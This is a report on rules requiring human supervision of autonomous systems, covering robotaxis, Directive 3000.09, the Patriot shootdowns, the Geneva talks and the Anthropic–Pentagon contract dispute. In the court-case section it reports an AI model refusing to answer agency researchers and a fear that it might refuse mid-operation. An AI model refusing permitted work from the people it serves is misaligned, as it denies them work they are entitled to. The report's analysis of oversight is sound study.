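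In the United States, federal rules cover the vehicle and states regulate how companies operate it. No general federal rule requires a human to watch a robotaxi. California's permit for driverless testing requires continuous remote monitoring of the vehicle's status, according to the NTSB. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas has required state authorisation for commercial driverless services since May 2026. The company must declare, among other things, that its cars can follow traffic law and reach a safe state if the automation fails. The conditions do not include a remote watcher.

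Companies have meanwhile removed the human watcher from some cars. Waymo has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020. Its remote staff give guidance when a car signals for help, but Waymo says they do not steer it. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service with a few Cybercabs, which lack a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal and mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If the service ran into trouble, a safety monitor could return to the driver's seat of an ordinary robotaxi, but a Cybercab would need controls installed first.

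NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle met federal standards. It then ordered Tesla to provide information, including the number of cars, where they operate and whether a human can drive them with temporary controls. Tesla can be fined up to $27,874 a day if it doesn't answer fully, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. The questions listed there include whether a foot operates the brakes, but not how many people watch the cars remotely, and the fine would not apply to leaving a Cybercab unwatched.

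In October, the agency was also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). It put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The claim is only an allegation, but if it is correct, either nobody was watching those cars at the time or the people watching did not stop them. No public record shows which.

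### Which rules can anyone enforce?

The table applies the five tests of enforceability to these regimes. The UK entries describe how the act will work once the regulations exist.

| Regime | Is the breach defined? | Can an outsider detect it? | Who answers? | What follows? | What does the vehicle do unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona in 2018, person inside | Barely | Only after a crash | Operator, in practice | Prosecution or suspension of testing | Nothing specified |
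| US recall of Autopilot | Partly, as a defect | Partly, from tests and crash reports | Manufacturer | Recall and further inquiry | Warns, then suspends Autosteer |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, for the system | Yes, by testing the car | Manufacturer, with the driver responsible for driving | Loss of approval | Warns, then stops |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes, from tests and stored data | Manufacturer | Loss of approval | Requests a takeover, then stops |
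| German technical supervision | Mostly | Partly, from stored data | Keeper and supervisor | Fines or loss of permit | Enters a safe state |
| UK licensed operator | Depends on regulations | Depends on regulations | Licensed operator | Fines or loss of licence | Depends on the vehicle's authorisation |
| US robotaxis | Not for human watching, except in some state permits | Rarely | Company | Depends on the state | Enters a safe state, under some state rules |

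Regulation 157 meets all five tests, and Regulation 171 meets them for the car's equipment but not for the driver's actual attention. Germany comes close to meeting all five. Its main weakness is detection, because a log of approved manoeuvres shows that somebody answered the vehicle's requests but provides little evidence of whether anyone was ready between them. A regulator could test this by having a vehicle send an unannounced request and timing the answer.

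The Arizona order fails on almost every count, even though it relied on a human more than the other regimes did. American robotaxi rules have improved on it by making a company answerable, and some require a safe state, but they barely cover the remote staff who replaced the operator.

A rule can meet the tests without being strict enough. Regulation 157 is enforceable partly because it requires so little of the driver, and its safety depends on whether ten seconds is long enough for someone who has been reading email to understand the traffic around them. If ten seconds is too short for many drivers, a car could comply fully and still hand control to someone who is not ready.

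## How do armed forces require human judgment over weapons?

Armies had rules about staying on watch long before reactors or self-driving cars existed. Under the US Army's general orders, a sentry may quit the post only when properly relieved, and so must stay if the replacement is late. Article 95 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it an offence for a sentry to leave before relief, or to be asleep or drunk on post. In wartime, a court martial can impose the death penalty for any of these offences.

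Article 95 is a presence rule with a very severe penalty, and a sergeant can check compliance by walking round the posts at night. It explicitly makes sleeping an offence, whereas the US nuclear regulator had to argue that a sleeping reactor operator was not doing his job. But a sentry who is awake and sober but distracted has not broken the rule.

Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule, known as the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. This protects against one careless or malicious person, but much less against a mistake that both people make or a bad order that both obey.

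Both rules assume that a weapon does nothing until a person uses it. An autonomous weapon can choose the target itself, even when the person at the console is awake, sober and properly relieved.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

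Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, this rule governs design. It requires weapons to be built so that people can exercise judgment over them. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the word is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment can also come well before the shot. A commander who releases a weapon over a particular stretch of sea for one hour has exercised judgment about force, even if the weapon then selects which ship to attack.

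The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let a human "on the loop" step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes these but is not limited to them, so it can also cover weapons that nobody can override after activation.

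The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by its equipment, not by who is present, so a weapon still meets the definition when its operator is away. The armed services have to certify that operators are trained, and they write the doctrine and procedures that determine who sits at the console and for how long. The directive has no equivalent of the rule that a sentry must stay at the post until relieved.

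It is better on what the weapon must do by itself. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Many civilian rules on AI have nothing comparable.

Some weapons also need senior review, in which three high-ranking officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this depends on its intended use:

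| Weapon | Operator's role | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, crewed craft or deployed uncrewed craft against equipment | Can intervene and stop an engagement | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Nothing specific | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people | Nothing specific | Yes, twice |

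For bases and crewed craft, the second exemption covers only local defence against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for the review, but still did not forbid anyone to develop or deploy the weapons in the last row of the table.

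Senior officials review and approve types of weapon rather than individual attacks. They must verify many things, including that the training and controls have been shown to allow human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Few approval schemes for civilian AI deal with updates so directly.

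Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether these reviews happen. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record when a weapon qualifies for an exemption, but the working group of specialists that can advise on whether a weapon needs review does so only if the service asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 version. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had, saying he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps none had needed review, or the reviews were secret.

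The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need if any of four senior officials asks. A waiver doesn't lift the requirement for human judgment, but reviewers no longer verify that the weapon meets it. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require the department to publish them.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. The last group apparently includes software that only recommends targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the approvals, so each approval may have taken longer than that, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time.

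### "Always in the loop"

Officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it defines one category of weapons by their ability to attack without further human input.

The statement is defensible if "in the loop" means only that somebody chose to activate the weapon, but by that definition it would also be true of a landmine, since somebody laid it. The same official promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open whether the decision to fire a single shot counts.

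Another official went further and said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Even if this is accurate, it does not cover all autonomous weapons, because some do not use AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for approval.

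The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but it also describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". This is consistent with what the officials said about current practice, but not with what they said about the future. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any.

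### The Patriot shootings

Two accidents in 2003 show that a human supervisor may contribute little even when the rules put one in charge. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them with software. Depending on the mode, the crew either approves each launch or lets the system fire by itself.

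On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found several causes:

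- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered missiles from around the world instead of the threat that Iraq actually posed.
- The battery lacked some of the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived.
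- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the board thought, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the crews' operating procedures were largely automatic and that the crews had been trained to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill friendly aircrews. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

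The decision to shoot down the Tornado would satisfy most requirements for a human in the loop. Trained people were at their posts, examined the track and decided to fire. But all their information came from the machine they were supervising, and a second or third crew member looking at the same screen would probably have agreed with the first. A radio call to somebody with a different radar picture might have saved the aircraft, so a useful rule would have required a working radio link before the battery could fire on anything except a confirmed attack. Under such a rule, however, a crew with a broken radio might die waiting while a real missile approached.

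Directive 3000.09 came nine years later. It would probably have exempted Patriot from senior review, because Patriot is a defensive system that targets equipment under operator supervision. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and clear displays would still have applied, and they address the causes better than a rule about who approves the launch would.

### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

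On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for advances in AI. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in his memorandum he told the military to adopt AI faster but also acknowledged the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons. He called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This wording doesn't require human judgment, since a weapon that selects its own targets after a lawful order to activate it also respects the chain of command.

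Revising the directive is not alarming in itself. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave routine deadlines for reissuing directives as one reason for the 2023 version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

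The memorandum's 90-day deadline, which ended on 3 September, drew more criticism. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that anyone had properly analysed the risks, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of US troops, allies and civilians. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel US forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, at a time when the department's civilian-harm programme was losing people. He asked for answers by 26 June, but about a week after he wrote, NOTUS reported that he had not yet received a reply.

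The department does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 text remains the policy.

The department is making other changes without waiting for it. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore choose weapons and train crews before anyone outside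 the Pentagon knows what level of human judgment those weapons must allow.

### What Congress might require

The Pentagon could not rewrite a statute as it can its own directive. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

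The draft would put both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. It would also spell out what a weapon must have:

- a way for human operators to supervise it;
- a method of intervening or ending an engagement;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- enough monitoring data for its controllers;
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

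NOTUS objects that the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like. This is fair, because the list describes the weapon and not the operator, who could have every item on it and still approve each target in two seconds. The records would still be useful, because an investigator could compare what the weapon relied on with what the operator saw, which is the comparison that mattered in the Tornado case.

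The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they happen more often than deaths. A log of friendly aircraft that Patriots had briefly misclassified could have exposed the problem before anyone fired. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

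None of this is law yet. The full Senate has not taken up the bill, because a procedural vote to begin debate failed in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version the same month, 216 to 212. Committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes the final text as unfinished.

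If Congress doesn't enact a bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The next Congress might still revive the provisions on autonomous weapons, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. But a new bill would take months, and the Pentagon could issue its revised directive in the meantime.

### Nuclear launch

The two-person rule applies to the people who handle and launch nuclear weapons, but not to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The missile crew's job is to confirm that the order is authentic and carry it out, without reviewing whether it is wise.

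In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act attaches no penalty to this policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, but a later administration can drop that promise.

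The Senate committee's draft would go further than a declaration by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be one of the clearest supervision requirements anywhere, because it isn't qualified by the word "appropriate" and has no exemption for saturation attacks. However, it would not cover the information the president relies on to decide, and the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

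### The talks in Geneva

Other countries have been trying to agree on rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At a session in September 2026, the United States and Russia reportedly secured the removal from the draft text of a duty to check targets identified by AI. If so, the draft lost the part that would have mattered most for targeting software, which the US directive does not seem to cover. The expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

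The treaty's review conference met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties settled for "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

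The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both are reasonable, since the parties have agreed to draft a text, but the consensus rule still lets any one of them keep it from becoming law. That rule explains much of the result. In October, a call for negotiations had won the support of 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough.

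Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. But it does not specify how much a human must do, so a state can claim to comply using any of the arrangements in the American directive.

### How fixed should the requirement be?

The best argument for flexible wording comes from defence against a mass attack. Suppose that 30 drones and missiles will reach a ship within 90 seconds. If one officer must approve every shot, she has three seconds for each. That is too little time to think, so her approval would be nominal, and the delay could sink the ship. She can exercise more judgment by deciding beforehand which kinds of target the system may engage and when to switch it on.

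Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he signed a memorandum on 28 September that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, and says legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information. The memorandum does not change the rules on when operators may fire. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, but there is no mention of a similar duty for those who approve one, so a reviewer in doubt has some reason to approve.

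A flexible standard is hard to enforce. If nobody has defined "appropriate", an outside reviewer with complete records still couldn't tell whether a particular attack breached the directive. Procedures written for the worst case also tend to stay in use in ordinary conditions, as happened with the Patriot missile system.

Supporters of fixed limits emphasise that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. This makes it difficult to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful and to hold anyone responsible afterwards. The UN human rights office also worries that autonomous weapons that target people will spread to armed groups and criminals. Even Ukraine, which has an obvious need for fast weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol to limit autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість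 про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The Red Cross and the United States are fairly close on missile defence. The Red Cross wants binding bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest, but it is not asking for a human to approve every interception. The American exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that engage equipment. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that target people, which the directive allows after senior review, and about whether a government should be able to change the rules by itself.

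A fixed rule for autonomous defence could still allow fast responses. It could require a named commander to authorise automatic fire for a stated area and a few hours, after which the system would again need approval to fire. In the Iraq war there were only nine missiles to engage, so most batteries would have needed approval most of the time. Requiring approval would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. The rule would therefore also need to require a second source of information whenever there is time to consult one.

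## Can an AI supplier bind a military customer to human control?

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but it normally needs the other party's consent to change a contract. An AI supplier could therefore make human control a condition of sale that would survive a new directive. Anthropic had such a condition for its Claude models. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop it, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a risk to national security.

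### From contract talks to court

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

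That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

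Anthropic did not agree, arguing in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. According to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company had also offered to help make such weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

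At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei contract language and wrote, "we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

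The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, the California court ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. That statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

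On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this statute as not requiring malicious intent. The department's reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to a possible operation. The California judge had given little weight to what appear to be the same incidents, because Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the refusal and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation.

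On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the designation remains in effect unless the court decides otherwise. Such requests usually fail, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) gives this one better odds because one judge dissented and another court had reached a conflicting result.

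### Two ways to write the promise

Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language OpenAI published sets a narrower limit. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

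If the department issued a new directive in January that let a drone select and attack people without anyone's approval, using Claude to run that drone would still breach Anthropic's old terms, which prohibited the use itself. OpenAI's clause could permit the same use as soon as the directive took effect, without OpenAI's agreement, because a contract that refers to a policy "as amended" can change when the policy does. This is a realistic risk, since Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, about three months after OpenAI signed.

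OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues convincingly that the published text does not say this. The text gives the date of Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. Lawyers who want to fix the law as of a certain day use an explicit "freezing clause", and the published text has none, though an unpublished part might.

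The cited case law supports only part of the argument. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that a promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" covered future statutes too, which fits OpenAI's wording well. But several of the other cases concern new laws that forbade what a contract had promised. In one, Congress banned free railway passes, and a railway stopped honouring lifetime passes it had given to an injured couple. These cases do not show that a new permission cancels an old prohibition. If autonomous weapons became entirely lawful, the department could still keep a promise not to use a particular company's model to run them. A free-standing prohibition is therefore probably safe from a change in department policy, although Congress might be able to override it.

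OpenAI's clause may also prohibit very little under the current directive. It applies only where some rule "requires human control". Because the directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment, the department could argue that no rule requires human control over an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review.

The surveillance terms show that a firmer promise was possible. On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a sentence stating that they understood the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons.

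Google does not appear to have published comparable terms. Hegseth's January order covers any department contract for AI services, so a Google contract signed since then should allow any lawful use. It is unclear whether it also has a clause on weapons, and whether that clause depends on department policy.

Anthropic's wording also has a weakness, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons probably still allows officers to give only nominal review to the targets that Claude suggests. A supplier that wanted real human control would have to specify what the reviewing officer must see, how long the review must take and what record the officer must leave.

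### What a supplier can do about a breach

If a customer breaks its promise, a supplier can in principle suspend access, end the contract or sue. It first has to find out. The two companies' arrangements differ a great deal here:

| Step | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the breach | Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the system records for them | OpenAI runs classifiers and has cleared staff working with the department |
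| Suspend access | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Probably feasible, since OpenAI runs the safety software, but the published terms do not mention it |
| End the contract | Possible, but the deployed model could keep running | OpenAI says it could do this if the department violated the terms |
| Sue | Most of the evidence is in the department's hands | OpenAI would have some evidence of its own |

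OpenAI's prohibition has weaker wording but is easier to enforce. OpenAI supplies its models only from the cloud and can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not cover. The lack of an onboard model is an obstacle where an enemy can jam the radio link, but a drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and staff to recognise this use, and a request to rank objects in a photograph may look much the same whether or not a person checks the answer.

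Secrecy and resale both make enforcement harder. On a classified network, the supplier's cleared employees may see a violation but be unable to tell their own managers, a judge or a journalist. Anthropic's usage policy bound the platform partners through which the department used Claude, so Anthropic's most direct claim might be against a partner. That partner depends on the department for income, so it has little reason to complain about the department's conduct.

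A lawsuit would be slow, and the supplier might struggle to show what it had lost when the people harmed were strangers. Specifying damages in the contract could ease that problem. Judges may also hesitate to interfere with military operations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because it did not want "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtained AI during a war. A judge would probably also refuse a supplier's request to halt the use of its model in the middle of a campaign.

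The largest obstacle is the customer's power to retaliate. An ordinary buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can shop elsewhere, but the department could also tell its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and it threatened to compel delivery. When Trump announced the phase-out, he warned Anthropic to be helpful or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Anthropic feared that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its agreement with the department.

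The September ruling may even penalise suppliers for being able to enforce their terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. On that reasoning, a supplier that can switch its model off is a greater risk than one that can't. The firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills would also count as a supply chain risk. The department accepted OpenAI having more technical control than Anthropic had, so it apparently tolerates such control as long as the supplier has agreed to all lawful uses.

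### A clause with a deadline

The department knows how to write an enforceable AI clause. In October 2026 it issued model contract language to implement Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk describes how it works:

1. Contractors may have to provide a way for users to report outputs that seem to break the principles.
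2. The department sends the contractor written notice of an apparent violation.
3. The contractor has 15 business days to respond.
4. If the contractor does not take the required corrective action, the department has a contractual basis to act, because compliance is a material requirement of the contract.

The guidance also covers subcontractors and lets officials ask how the supplier trained and tested the model. Officials can tailor the wording to each purchase, so it may be weaker in some contracts.

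A contract can include notice, a deadline and a duty to correct without setting a precise standard. It is surely harder to settle whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is ideologically neutral than whether an officer approved a strike, so vagueness cannot explain why the published part of OpenAI's contract has none of these terms for human control. A better explanation is that the department wanted its suppliers to promise neutrality but did not want to promise them human control.

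The civilian General Services Administration has dealt with resale similarly. Its new clause on language models, effective 19 October, requires contractors to pass certain duties on to subcontractors and to report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. Contractors can be responsible even for models they do not control, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A clause on human control could bind integrators in the same way, passing duties from the supplier through the integrator to the department.

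A supplier could not simply copy this procedure unchanged, because it cannot watch a classified strike the way the department can read a chatbot's answers. A clause binding the department to human control would need a source of evidence, such as approval logs that a cleared inspector acceptable to both sides could examine. It would also need a deadline shorter than 15 business days, because a weapon could attack many people in that time.

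### Who should decide?

The case for the department rests on democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Suppliers' restrictions could also cause practical problems. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If he is right, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. And if ten suppliers each had different red lines, officers would have trouble knowing which tools they could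 rely on.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of this, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concern broad areas of use, not particular missions. The argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer that sets a maximum load does not take over the air force's authority, and an AI developer that considers its model too unreliable to choose targets is making a similar judgement. This argument works well for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection is mainly moral, although a company can have moral reasons not to sell something.

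A statute that allowed a weapon would have more democratic legitimacy than a department directive, because an elected legislature would have passed it. The department can change a directive without a vote or even an announcement, so "any lawful use" partly means whatever the customer currently permits itself.

Both sides agree that the department can refuse to buy from Anthropic, and the California court said so explicitly. They disagree about whether it can also impose a wider ban. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials have asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, warning that companies cannot keep safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The officials' position seems stronger, because declining to buy protects the military from terms it cannot accept,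 while a wider ban mostly discourages other companies from asking for such terms.

Even if a supplier won this argument, it could bind the department only in the use of its own product. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. If one of them supplied the model for an autonomous drone, the drone would still attack without a human decision, and the department would not have violated Anthropic's prohibition.

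## Can people supervise an AI system continuously?

An army could promise its AI supplier that an officer will watch every drone the supplier's model controls, and keep that promise, but the officer would still have to notice when the model chose the wrong target. If that happened once a fortnight, she would spend nearly all her working hours looking at a screen on which nothing was wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and found that people do it badly, even when they try hard.

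### Watching for rare events

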